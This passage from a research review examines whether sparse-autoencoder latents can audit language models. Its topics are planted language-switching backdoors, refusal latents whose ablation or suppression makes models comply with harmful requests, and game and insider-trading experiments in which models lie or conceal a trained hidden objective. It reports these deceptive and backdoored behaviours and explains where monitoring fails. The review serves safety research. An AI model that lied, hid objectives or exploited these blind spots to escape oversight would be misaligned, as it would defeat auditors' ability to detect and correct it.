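One latent in an early layer of Gemma 2 fired on words such as "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it either had no visible effect or made the model repeat "school". Another latent, much later in the model, had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it moderately made the model write fluently about hair. Among thousands of randomly chosen latents, few scored highly on both. High input scores were common in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, while latents in the middle tended to score low on both. When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with an output score below 0.1, the result on a steering benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. *Enhancing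 SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that the latents whose activations best track a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering.

An audit that filters latents by activity can therefore keep the wrong ones even when the analysis dataset contains the trigger, because the latents active on the trigger are mostly ones that detect it.

### Training without the trigger

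Antoun and colleagues say the trigger-free condition approximates a blind audit, in which the analyst suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger. The SAEs in this condition still had strong detectors at layer 15. The best F1 was 0.82 for French, in an attention SAE, and 0.91 for German, in an MLP SAE. Steering with one residual latent switched the output to French on 91% of clean prompts, and steering with another switched it to German on 93%.

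The detectors are unlikely to be ordinary French or German latents. The pretraining mixture contains a great deal of French, so a latent for French would fire constantly on the controls and have low precision. The detectors more likely respond to unusual Latin words, or to some other property of the phrase that occasionally appears in normal text. They weaken the evidence that an SAE in the ordinary condition learned the trigger from very few examples, because SAEs that saw no examples scored nearly as high as the ordinary condition's F1 of 0.946.

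The SAEs behind the high steering rates did not preserve the backdoor well. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE reconstruction, before removing any latent, the rate of triggered switching fell to 16% for French and 0% for German. Most of what carried the backdoor at that point in the model was in the reconstruction error, where an auditor studying only the latents would miss it. Both SAEs fell below the 50% needed for a valid ablation test, so it is unknown whether any of their latents took part in the real mechanism.

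An SAE can have a latent that detects the trigger perfectly and still lose the information that makes the model switch languages. This happened in some enriched SAEs too, so the trigger's absence from the training text does not fully explain it. At layer 15, the residual SAEs with a target of five active latents per token had perfect detectors for both triggers, but their reconstructions reduced switching to 0% for French and to 11% and 33% for German. The SAEs with only one active latent per token kept it at 82% or more.

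At layer 26 the pattern reversed. Detection was weak, with a best F1 of 0.17 for French, but the reconstruction preserved the switch. Ablating the selected latents reduced the share of French continuations from 75% to 39%, and of German ones from 92% to 39%. The French drop was much larger than in either condition where the SAEs were trained on data containing the trigger. With an F1 that low, the latents must fire on plenty of ordinary text or miss most of the triggers, so nobody would have picked them out as signs of a backdoor.

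Steering the 8B model produced German on 93% of clean prompts in the trigger-free condition, but never on more than 7% in the other two. Antoun and colleagues attribute the low rates to the model's training text, less than 1% of which was German. But the 93% rate shows that steering along one direction is enough to make this model write German, so the selection of latents may be a better explanation. An SAE trained on text containing the trigger can learn a latent for it. That latent ranks first, but it hardly fires on clean prompts, so its steering scale is tiny. An ordinary German latent fires on German text and translation requests, so its F1 is low and it may never be tested. The layer-by-layer runs on French produced only 80 candidates from 31 SAEs with 131,072 latents each.

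Even in the trigger-free condition, the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which latents to test. They also knew from earlier work to look at the last token of the trigger. A blind auditor would have neither advantage and could not compute an F1 score. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also uses triggered prompts when it compares a clean model with its backdoored counterpart.

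An auditor could instead steer with every latent and read the outputs. With the settings of Antoun and colleagues, this would take about 52 million continuations for one SAE with 131,072 latents. The output score of Arad and colleagues would need far less compute, at one pass through the model per latent. It is also one of the few selection rules that can pick out a silent latent, because it does not require text that activates the latent. However, it favours latents whose directions already point towards particular words, so it may miss the Gaperon trigger, whose representation does not resemble French through most of the model.

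Even if the search succeeded and found a latent that makes the model write French, this would be expected in an English–French model and would not suggest that three Latin words can activate the latent. The trigger-free SAEs therefore contain a means of producing the behaviour but little evidence of a backdoor.

### What the backdoor shares with ordinary French

An SAE that never saw the trigger could still learn something useful because the backdoor uses components the model already had. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared the attention heads involved in the trigger with those normally involved in choosing an output language. To find the trigger heads, they contrasted the real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. To find the language heads, they contrasted a passage that began in French, German, Italian or Spanish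 with the same passage beginning in English.

Across all three model sizes, each trigger shared three to six of its top ten heads with its target language. Two random sets of ten would almost never share that many. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, used many of the same heads, so the shared heads are not a by-product of the poisoning. The head that contributed most to both sets tended to produce similar output for the French trigger and for ordinary French text.

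This helps explain why trigger-free SAEs can learn good latents for steering. The pretraining mixture has plenty of ordinary French, so an SAE is likely to learn latents for it, and steering with such a latent activates components that the trigger also uses. Removing these shared components would not necessarily remove the backdoor. When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German continuations, with or without the trigger. The ablation had no noticeable effect on French in the two larger models, which they attributed to the large amount of French in the training text. These models probably have other ways to produce French.

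The trigger-specific part of the mechanism comes earlier and is harder to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English at each layer. On natural French text, the classifiers were right at every layer. On triggered prompts, they mostly output "English" through the middle and late layers and changed to "French" only at the very end, although corrupting the signal at any of those layers would have stopped the switch. An auditor who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would have seen nothing unusual. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the natural French direction, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. Their evidence for where the signal lies is therefore weaker than their evidence that the classifiers miss it.

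The French and German triggers also activate some of the same latents. In the 8B model's best residual SAE, one latent was the top detector for both. Antoun and colleagues found at least one shared detector in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model, and in none of the ten they could compare in the smallest model. Because the contrast data included no other Latin phrases, some of these latents may respond to odd Latin in general.

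Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, provide evidence that does not depend on SAEs. They briefly trained the 8B Gaperon model on English text that stayed in English after one of the triggers, which teaches the model to ignore that trigger. Removing either language backdoor this way also removed the other and weakened a backdoor for lowercase text that the researchers had added after pretraining.

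An auditor who found one trigger might therefore be able to disable others without knowing them. But every trigger in the study was a sequence of three uncommon words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases. The effect also depended on what the backdoor did. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, including two that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Removing the backdoors for language, sentiment or letter case left these two almost intact. If a backdoor of that kind shares less with the model's normal behaviour, an SAE trained without its trigger would presumably help an auditor even less than the Gaperon SAEs did.

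## Refusal features held silent by other features

In the Gaperon experiments, an SAE or an auditor could miss the trigger because the text lacked it. But a latent can also stay silent on text that contains what it responds to, because other latents push it below its threshold. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on refusal. When a chat model answers a harmful request, the latents that normally make it refuse may not fire even though they received plenty of input.

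### Undriven and suppressed latents

A latent fires if $p - n > \theta$, where $p$ is the total input pushing it towards firing, $n$ is the total input pushing against it and $\theta$ is its threshold. If $\theta$ is 1, a latent with $p = 0.2$ and $n = 0$ is silent because almost nothing drives it. A latent with $p = 5$ and $n = 4.8$ has the same net input of 0.2 and is also silent, but it would fire at a strength of 5 without the opposing latents. Activity filters and attribution scores treat these two latents alike, but the difference matters when a model has complied with a harmful request. An undriven refusal latent suggests that the model did not represent the request as harmful, whereas a suppressed one suggests that it did, but that something else in the prompt outweighed this.

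Ameisen and colleagues found their suppressed latents by comparing two prompts, which only works if someone already suspects what is missing. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, propose a score that is meant to find such latents automatically. They use transcoders and compute two quantities for each latent $f$ on a given prompt:

$$\alpha_f = e_f \cdot \bar r, \qquad \gamma_f = \sum_{j:\, w_{jf} < 0} \bar a_j\, |w_{jf}|$$

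The encoder alignment $\alpha$ measures how far the residual stream, averaged over the prompt's tokens, points along the latent's encoder direction. The suppression strength $\gamma$ is the total inhibition from the latent's suppressors, which are the active latents with a negative connection to it. The strength of the connection from suppressor $j$, $w_{jf}$, depends only on the weights, and $\bar a_j$ is that suppressor's average activation.

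The remaining term is safety criticality, $\mathrm{SC}(f)$. It is the share of refused prompts that the model answers once the researchers ablate $f$, counting only prompts on which $f$ was active. The score is the product

$$\mathrm{CAP}(f) = z_\alpha(f)\cdot z_\gamma(f)\cdot \mathrm{SC}(f)$$

where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\gamma$ are the averages of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ over all refused prompts. Swain and Dutta express them in standard deviations above or below the mean for latents whose ablation changed at least one refusal.

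Encoder alignment corresponds to $p - n$ rather than to the drive $p$, because the residual stream already contains what the suppressors wrote. A heavily suppressed latent can therefore have a negative alignment, and Swain and Dutta would miss it because they count a latent as suppressed only if its alignment is positive. Adding $\gamma$ back to $\alpha$ would probably give a better estimate of the drive.

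Multiplying the standardised values for alignment and suppression also causes a problem, because a latent that is below average on both gets a positive score. On three of the five models in the study, 17 of the 30 top-scoring latents were below average on both. A high score alone therefore does not show that a latent is unusually suppressed.

Still, the values below the threshold seem to contain useful information. Swain and Dutta trained a simple classifier to distinguish refused prompts from harmless ones on Gemma-2-2B. It scored 0.657 using the activations of 50 latents and 0.788 using the three terms for the same latents, where 0.5 is chance. Encoder alignment had the largest weights, probably because it varies between prompts even when the latent's activation is zero on all of them.

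### From 5.9 million latents to 50

The study covered Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B-IT, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Each model answered 86,157 harmful and harmless prompts from a public collection, and another language model judged whether it had refused. Measuring criticality took about 12 minutes per latent on Qwen3-8B, so testing the whole dictionary on one processor would have taken about 135 years. Swain and Dutta instead filtered the latents by their activations and tested 50 per model.

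| Requirement on Qwen3-8B | Latents left |
|---|---|
| None (36 layers with 163,840 latents each) | 5,898,240 |
| Among the 100 most active latents on at least one prompt | 35,831 |
| Recorded on at least 10 refused prompts | 3,015 |
| More total activation on refused prompts than on harmless ones | 1,670 |
| At least 1.5 times as much | 1,080 |
| Among the 50 with the most consistent difference | 50 |

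The main text describes the 35,831 latents as those that fire on at least one prompt. According to the appendices, however, Swain and Dutta stored only the 100 most active latents for each prompt. About 59,000 latents, or 1% of the dictionary, are active on a typical prompt, so the 35,831 could not include every latent that fired. This cap removed more than 99% of the dictionary before the filter began.

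The requirement of 10 refused prompts then removed 92% of the remaining latents. Swain and Dutta added it after an early attempt on Gemma-2-2B that ranked latents by how much more strongly they fired on refused prompts. The top 50 all fired very strongly, but on only one to three refused prompts and on no harmless ones. Swain and Dutta consider these latents statistical artefacts, and most of them probably are, but a latent for a trigger that appeared in three of the 86,157 prompts would show the same pattern.

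The next two steps compare total activation. If $N_{f,c}$ is the number of prompts in category $c$ on which latent $f$ is active, and $\bar a_{f,c}$ its mean activation on them, the total is

$$M_c(f) = \bar a_{f,c}\, N_{f,c}$$

This total depends on how many prompts the category has. Gemma-2-2B had 43,095 harmless prompts and 19,739 refused ones, so a latent needed about 3.3 times as much activation per refused prompt as per harmless prompt to reach the ratio of 1.5. On Qwen3-8B, where the categories were similar in size, it needed about 1.6 times as much.

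For the final ranking, Swain and Dutta divided the difference between a latent's mean activations in the two categories by its typical variation within them. This ranking did not reliably identify the latents that mattered. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latents ranked 41st and 49th changed 79% and 65% of the refusals tested. The cap of 50 excluded another 57 latents from testing on that model, and some of those presumably mattered too.

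The choice of prompts also affected the result. Swain and Dutta repeated the whole procedure with HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, this recovered 33 of the 39 latents that had passed the ablation test with the original prompts, but on Qwen3-1.7B it recovered only 15 of 50. They attribute the differences to types of harm that only one collection covered.

The method can find latents that are silent on some prompts but misses those that are silent on all of them, because a candidate must have been among the most active latents on at least ten refused prompts. Researchers could compute encoder alignment and suppression strength for a latent that never fires, but ablating it would do nothing, so they would have to measure its criticality by steering. Even then, they would be unlikely to find a hidden trigger. A trigger latent is normally silent on clean text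 because nothing in the text activates it, not because other latents suppress it.

### Ablating and weakening refusal latents

Between 78% and 100% of the 50 candidate latents per model changed at least one refusal into compliance when Swain and Dutta ablated them. One change in up to 100 attempts is a weak criterion, but many latents changed far more refusals. Ablating the most influential one, on Gemma-3-4B-IT, changed 82.5% of refusals.

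The results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B are harder to interpret because these are base models, which continue text and do not normally refuse requests. The judge counted many evasive continuations as refusals. In one published example, which Swain and Dutta chose because the behaviour changed so much, Gemma-2-2B answered a request with a grammar exercise before ablation and a literary exercise afterwards. The results for Qwen3-8B are more convincing because it gives clear refusals. For this model, 42 of the 50 candidates passed, and the best changed 53.8% of refusals.

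To see whether suppression occurs without any intervention, Swain and Dutta paired refused requests with reworded versions that asked for the same thing and that the model answered. They published results for ten latents in each of the three chat models. In the 30 latents, activation and suppression usually moved in opposite directions:

| | Activation fell | Activation rose |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression rose | 19 latents | 2 latents |
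| Suppression fell | 1 latent | 8 latents |

Suppression rose two- to fourfold on the highest-scoring latents in this comparison. On Qwen3-1.7B, it quadrupled for the top latent, whose average activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9. However, the comparison leaves out the four highest-scoring latents on Gemma-3-4B-IT and those ranked second to fourth on Qwen3-1.7B, so it only partly tests the score.

None of the 30 latents had its average activation fall to zero. Even the one that lost 80% of its activation would have passed a filter that keeps every latent that fires, although it could have been dropped if the filter capped the number of latents kept. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that suppression weakens latents than that it hides them.

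Some of the decline may also come from how Swain and Dutta chose the prompts. For each latent, they started from the refused prompts on which it was most active, so almost any rewording would tend to lower its activation. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) provide a useful comparison in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, because they measured both rewordings that got past refusal and rewordings that failed. Compared with an openly harmful version of the same request, refusal latents were 73% less active on Gemma-2-2B and 40% less active on Llama-3.1-8B when the rewording got past refusal, but only 18% and 10% less active when the model still refused.

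Yeo and colleagues also found that latents for harmful content help activate the refusal latents, so suppression may not explain the whole decline. Pushing the harm latents to negative values reduced the refusal latents' activation by about half in both models, while doing the same to random latents reduced it by 5% and 19%. On Gemma, successful rewordings also reduced the harm latents' activation by 49%, so the refusal latents may have become less active partly because the harm latents were activating them less. On Llama, the harm latents' activation fell by only 10%, which makes this explanation less likely.

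More suppression doesn't always lower a latent's activation. On Gemma-2-2B, Swain and Dutta found that suppression rose three- to sevenfold for all ten latents they compared, but only three became less active on the prompt. Some of the others fired only while the model was writing its answer, and three became more active as the prompts got longer. The suppression term counts only negative connections, so it can rise even when positive input rises by more.

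The best evidence that suppression can cause compliance comes from an experiment by Swain and Dutta. They left the refused prompts unchanged and multiplied the activations of a latent's suppressors. The table also includes a control with random active latents from the same layers.

| Intervention | Change in the latent's activation | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressors × 2 | −24% | 9% |
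| Suppressors × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressors × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random latents × 8 | −6% | 5% |

The suppressors clearly had more effect than random latents. But they also affect the rest of the model, so the target latent may not be responsible for all of the change. Holding the target latent at its original activation while amplifying its suppressors would have separated the two effects.

When Swain and Dutta returned individual latents in Gemma-2-2B to their original activations, the model refused again on only 27 of 182 reworded prompts. They conclude that refusal depends on several latents together. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, the latent with the highest criticality became 16% more active on reworded prompts, so a latent can be necessary for refusal even if rewording doesn't weaken it.

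*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that suppression of safety latents does not predict whether a jailbreak attempt succeeds. One of its case studies agreed with this finding. The attempt failed, and the suppressed latents seemed to concern recipes, not safety.

### Dormant latents that become active after ablation

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found silent latents by accident in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, because they selected latents by their weights rather than their activity. They started with the SAE latents whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, then searched for smaller sets whose ablation made the model comply. This left 110 latents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 2,538 for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B.

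Prakash and colleagues found that 77 of the Llama latents and 1,656 of the Gemma latents were inactive on prompts for which the search had selected them. Leaving these latents out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts on which it overcame refusal from about 600 to 372 on Llama and from about 280 to 103 on Gemma, out of 861, even though ablating an inactive latent only sets a zero to zero. They attribute the drop to inactive latents that start firing and take over the role of the active ones when only the active ones are ablated. A filter that removed latents inactive on each prompt would have discarded them before anyone could discover this effect.

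In a follow-up on Llama, Prakash and colleagues ablated the active latents, and 74% of the dormant ones became active. But about 97% of those fired on the marker that opens every text. The model processes this marker before the rest of the prompt, so a latent that fires there cannot be responding to the harmful request. Yeo and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Prakash's, excluded the marker from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative.

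The dormant latents may still influence refusal, since later tokens can draw on information stored at the marker. When Prakash and colleagues forced them to fire there on Gemma, the model treated harmless questions as dangerous, and at higher strengths it replied "Meditation is illegal and I will not answer your question." On Llama, the same intervention produced only garbled text that repeated "no". Prakash and colleagues did not measure whether negative connections had kept the latents silent, so the latents may instead be backups that the model normally doesn't drive.

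Choosing latents by their direction avoids the activity filter but can miss other latents. On Qwen3-8B, Swain and Dutta found that their highest-scoring latents pointed away from the refusal direction. Of the ten latents they compared, six became less active on reworded prompts. Ranking by direction put one of those six in the top five, while ranking by Swain and Dutta's score put four there. Ten latents are too few to settle which method is better, and it is odd that latents needed for refusal point away from the refusal direction.

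A feature's activity can also overstate its effect. Kazei found a latent for apologies that fired on 97% of refusals, but pushing the activations along its direction never made the model begin with an apology.

### Latents that miss relevant text

Small changes in wording can silence latents unrelated to refusal. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" with versions with up to five added adjectives, such as "yellow". Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun went silent when adjectives were added, and longer descriptions silenced more of them. If each latent stood for an independent property, the adjectives should have added latents without removing any. The pattern was broadly the same in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

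For one SAE on the smallest model, Bolik and colleagues looked at lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun, about 80% of these had an input total close to zero, and few had a strongly negative one. They take this as evidence against suppression in most cases. They are probably right, but a total near zero could also come from large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, as in the example with $p = 5$ and $n = 4.8$. To rule this out, they would have to measure the two separately.

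Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably latents fire on text that should activate them. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar passages. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. To check whether bad passages caused the failures, human raters compared some of the new passages that had not activated the latent with the originals. They rated 79% as indistinguishable, compared with 83% for passages that had activated it.

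Most latents did well, but of 1,347 easily interpreted latents in a large Gemma 2 SAE, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of 0.2 or less. One known cause is absorption: because training rewards sparsity, a latent for mathematics may not activate on algebra if the dictionary has a separate latent for algebra. An auditor who reads only the texts that activate the mathematics latent would have no reason to suspect that it misses algebra.

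If a latent fires independently on each relevant text with a probability of 0.2, an auditor needs 14 such texts for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once. With a probability of 0.9, two are enough. A single prompt that contains the right concept may therefore fail to activate a latent even when nothing suppresses it.

Latents in larger dictionaries were less reliable. Their average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Enlarging a dictionary to cover rarer concepts may therefore make its latents less reliable, but this is uncertain for the rarest ones because Tian and colleagues tested only latents that had at least 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened versions of those passages. These requirements excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs, including any that respond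 only to a rare trigger.

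## Tests of features labelled as deception

An auditor who suspects a model of deceiving its users could search a dictionary for latents with labels such as "deception" and check whether they fire. Templeton and colleagues found such latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, and steering with them changed what the model wrote. They also cautioned that knowing about lies is different from telling them. This check works only if the latents fire when the model itself is lying, and the evidence on that is mostly discouraging.

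### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, adapted the party game Secret Hitler so that lying is the easiest way to win. The model plays the hidden leader of the Fascist faction and reads a prewritten transcript of the first five rounds. In the sixth, the other players are about to vote on making it president, which would win it the game, and two of them demand to know its faction. A rule forbids lying, but nobody enforces it. The prompt also tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether models lie without encouragement.

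All 38 models lied at least once, in between two and 30 trials each. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten. When the researchers renamed the factions snails and slugs, all six models they tried still lied at least once.

DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published SAEs for Gemma 2, to examine what happened inside a model. They chose latents by searching the automatic labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood", without using any examples of the model lying. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies. The only one that activated reliably had a label about secrecy. It may have been responding to the prompt, since the game is called Secret Agenda and its rules mention secret loyalties and hidden roles. Testing a version in which the model has nothing to hide would help settle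 this, but they left further controls to future work.

The steering experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE and a steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. They tested more than 100 hand-picked latents, mostly chosen for labels related to deception, identity or concealment, which were turned down to −1 or up to +1. The model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Even turning the latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" up or down made no difference. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the tool worked on a simpler concept.

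There were three exceptions. Turning down three latents at once occasionally stopped the lying but left the model barely coherent. Turning up a latent labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions. Turning up one for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. An auditor selecting latents by label would have had no reason to try the one about formal declarations.

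The failures don't show that the labelled latents play no part in lying. If several latents contribute to a lie, turning down one of them may change nothing, much as restoring a single refusal latent rarely restored refusal in Swain and Dutta's experiments. Some of the same latents also seem to affect whether a model says false things. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports an experiment that steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire latents for deception and role-play, including the one for tactical deception, and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model's truthfulness was 0.44 with the latents turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. We can't tell from this comparison whether turning them down helped or turning them up simply damaged the answers. Repeating a misconception is also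 different from lying to win a game.

### What the insider-trading test compared

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a second test in which latents did separate the cases. They built 149 prompts from an earlier scenario in which a stock-trading agent receives an inside tip, gave them to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it without making it, or did anything else, which they counted as refusal. They then ranked each latent $i$ by the difference between its average activations on trades and refusals:

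$$D_i = \left|\,\bar f_{i,\,\text{trade}} - \bar f_{i,\,\text{refusal}}\,\right|$$

This time they had examples of both behaviours when selecting latents and did not rely on labels. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, trades and refusals formed visible clusters for this model's SAE and for one trained on a smaller Llama model.

This probably has little to do with deception. In the original scenario, the agent lies by hiding the tip when it reports to its manager, whereas this test compared making the trade with refusing it. The top latents in the smaller model's SAE had labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places an order contains a quantity and looks like code, so these latents may just have detected the order.

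DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work better for compliance in structured domains than for strategic lying. But the two tests also used different methods. The lying game was tested with individual latents chosen by label, while the compliance test used the combined activity of latents, with known outcomes to guide the ranking. A fair comparison would have applied the second method to the game as well, contrasting lies with honest answers.

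### Talk about deception and acts of deception

DeLeeuw and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of the labelled latents. The automatic labels may be inaccurate, or strategic deception may arise from a computation spread over many latents, none of which represents it alone. A third possibility is that the labels are accurate for the text they were based on, but that this text contains a lot of talk about deception and few cases of a model deceiving anyone.

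The usual labelling procedure makes this plausible. For one Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, Neuronpedia shows labels written by the language model GPT-4o mini and examples from 24,576 passages of the Pile, each 128 tokens long. A passage that short can easily contain the word "betrayal" or an accusation of fraud. But a labeller usually has to know both what the speaker believes and what the speaker says to recognise a lie. In Secret Agenda, the model learns its role at the start of the transcript and contradicts it at the end.

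Goodfire's SAE has more suitable training data, at least in format. Goodfire trained it on Llama's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the collection of chatbot conversations that Kissane and colleagues used. Some of these conversations may include deception, but a labeller who saw only the transcript often couldn't tell that the chatbot was lying.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) provide the most direct test in *Among Us*. They had models play another game of hidden roles, in which two impostors try to kill five crewmates without being caught. They selected latents using honest and deceptive examples from a different task, in which a model answered questions while pretending to be either honest or dishonest, and took the latents that differed most between the two. They then measured how well each latent distinguished impostors from crewmates in the game, using AUROC, the probability that a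 randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one (0.5 is chance).

| Label of the latent | AUROC in the game |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Descriptions of deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
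| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The latent in the last row fired more for the honest players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it tracks the analysis of deception rather than deception itself, which makes sense because crewmates spend their meetings discussing who is lying. An auditor who trusted its label would have accused the wrong players. The latent for acts of deception, however, roughly matched its label. The third explanation therefore seems right for some latents but not others, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

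Four more latents, all with labels about honesty or factual information, scored exactly 0.500. A latent that never fires gets this score because it gives every example the same value. These four probably never fired during the game, even though they had been among the best at distinguishing honest from dishonest answers in the other task.

One weakness of the test is that the prompt states each model's role. Latents could therefore distinguish impostors from crewmates by detecting the role, whether or not the player was deceiving anyone at that moment. The best detectors in this game were also poor controls, as many were in the Gaperon models. Small steering changes did not alter the impostors' behaviour, and large ones made them hallucinate.

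A classifier trained on many latents at once could detect a computation spread over them. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained classifiers on all 131,072 latents of a Gemma 2 27B SAE. After each response, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No", and recorded the latents at the final token. They trained one classifier on 1,000 examples from a general collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. For comparison, they trained another on half of the dataset they were testing and evaluated it on the other half.

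| Kind of lie | AUROC, trained on the general collection | AUROC, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Giving wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Classifiers on the original activations scored within 0.03 of these values in every case, so the SAE had lost little of the information. For three of the four kinds of lie, the latents together contained a clear signal, but finding it required examples of that kind of lie. This is consistent with a distributed computation, but the classifiers could also have relied on a few good latents with unhelpful labels.

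The three explanations call for different remedies. Better labelling models would help if the labels are inaccurate, but not much if the example texts contain no lies. In that case, researchers would have to relabel the latents using text in which a model deceives someone. If the signal is spread over many latents, even perfect labels for each one would not be enough.

### Latents for keeping a secret

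*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports a more successful attempt to control deception. It defines deception as withholding information because of an explicit instruction. Each of the 100 prompts gave Qwen3-4B a random string, told it to keep the string hidden, and then had a user ask for it. A response counted as deceptive if it did not reveal the string. Most people would call this confidentiality, since the model can comply without saying anything false.

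The researchers selected latents on prompts that contained deceptive behaviour. In each prompt's attribution graph, they started from words such as "private" and "hidden", followed the connections towards the output, and noted latents related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a latent if steering with it turned a deceptive response into a non-deceptive one or the reverse. The resulting list has 112 entries but only 108 distinct latents, because three appear more than once under slightly different names. Only two of the labels mention deception, and most are variations on "secret" or "hiding".

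For the main experiment, Lim and colleagues took the ten latents that appeared on the most prompts, from "obscuring information" (95 of 100) down to "negation" (55). They changed each activation $a$ to

$$a + 5a = 6a \quad\text{(raising)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad a - 5a = -4a \quad\text{(lowering)}$$

Lowering all ten latents made the model reveal the string on every prompt where it had kept it hidden. Raising them made it withhold the string on 21% of the prompts where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the string on half of the prompts where it had kept it hidden, so raising them doesn't consistently make the model more deceptive. Changes this large, in either direction, may disrupt the model's handling of the instruction.

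The top ten latents had significantly more effect than the control groups, which were 100 random sets of ten latents from the rest of the list. This comparison favours the top ten, because Lim and colleagues had chosen them for being active on these same prompts. The steering multiplies activations, so a control latent could not directly affect the output on any prompt where it didn't fire. The reported significance, $p < 0.001$, is also too strong, because 100 control groups can't justify a value below about 0.01, even if the top ten had more effect than all of them.

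A smaller experiment partly addresses the problem of inactive controls. The latents for "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" had the most connections to the others in the top ten. Lowering just these two made the model reveal the string on every prompt where it had previously hidden the string, compared with an average of 46% of those prompts for the 28 pairs of the other eight. Those eight were less often active, but each appeared on at least 55 prompts, so the comparison is better evidence that the two latents matter.

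The features that represent the string as secret probably matter because they carry the instruction. If a model no longer represents the string as secret, it has no reason to withhold it, and the effect resembles deleting "it needs to stay hidden" from the prompt. In Secret Agenda, nobody tells the model to hide its faction, so it has to infer that lying would help. The success of Lim and colleagues is therefore compatible with the failure of DeLeeuw and colleagues, and suggests that features of an instructed behaviour are easier to find than features of a strategy the model chooses.

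### Concealment, confession and averaging

A small independent analysis from 2026 looked at concealment that came from training instead of an instruction. It used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective and not to admit it. The dataset contained 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, one concealing the objective and one confessing it, so the analyst had thousands of deceptive examples when selecting latents. For each response, the analyst averaged the model's activations at layer 50 over all tokens, passed the average through Goodfire's SAE, and compared the two groups. With 65,536 latents, a difference had to have a p-value below

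$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

to count as significant, and 43 latents passed.

Some of these latents seem to reflect wording more than intent. One often fired on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on replies that praised the question before changing the subject. The test also had the model process prepared responses, without the conversations that led to them, rather than compose lies itself. As a control, the analyst ran the same responses through the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective. The praise latent still showed half the difference it had shown in the trained model, which suggests that much of its signal came from the text. But the stock-phrase latent showed a difference eight times larger in the trained model than in the original, and a third latent showed almost no difference in the original. Since the text was identical,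 training must have changed how the model represented it.

The signal disappeared when the analyst averaged over whole conversations instead of the final response. As in CircuitLasso, averaging over more text dilutes a brief signal. The concealing and confessing versions share everything before the response. If that shared text has $n_p$ tokens and each response has $n_r$, a difference of $\Delta \bar x_r$ between the averages of the two responses shrinks to

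$$\Delta \bar x = \frac{n_r}{n_p+n_r}\,\Delta \bar x_r$$

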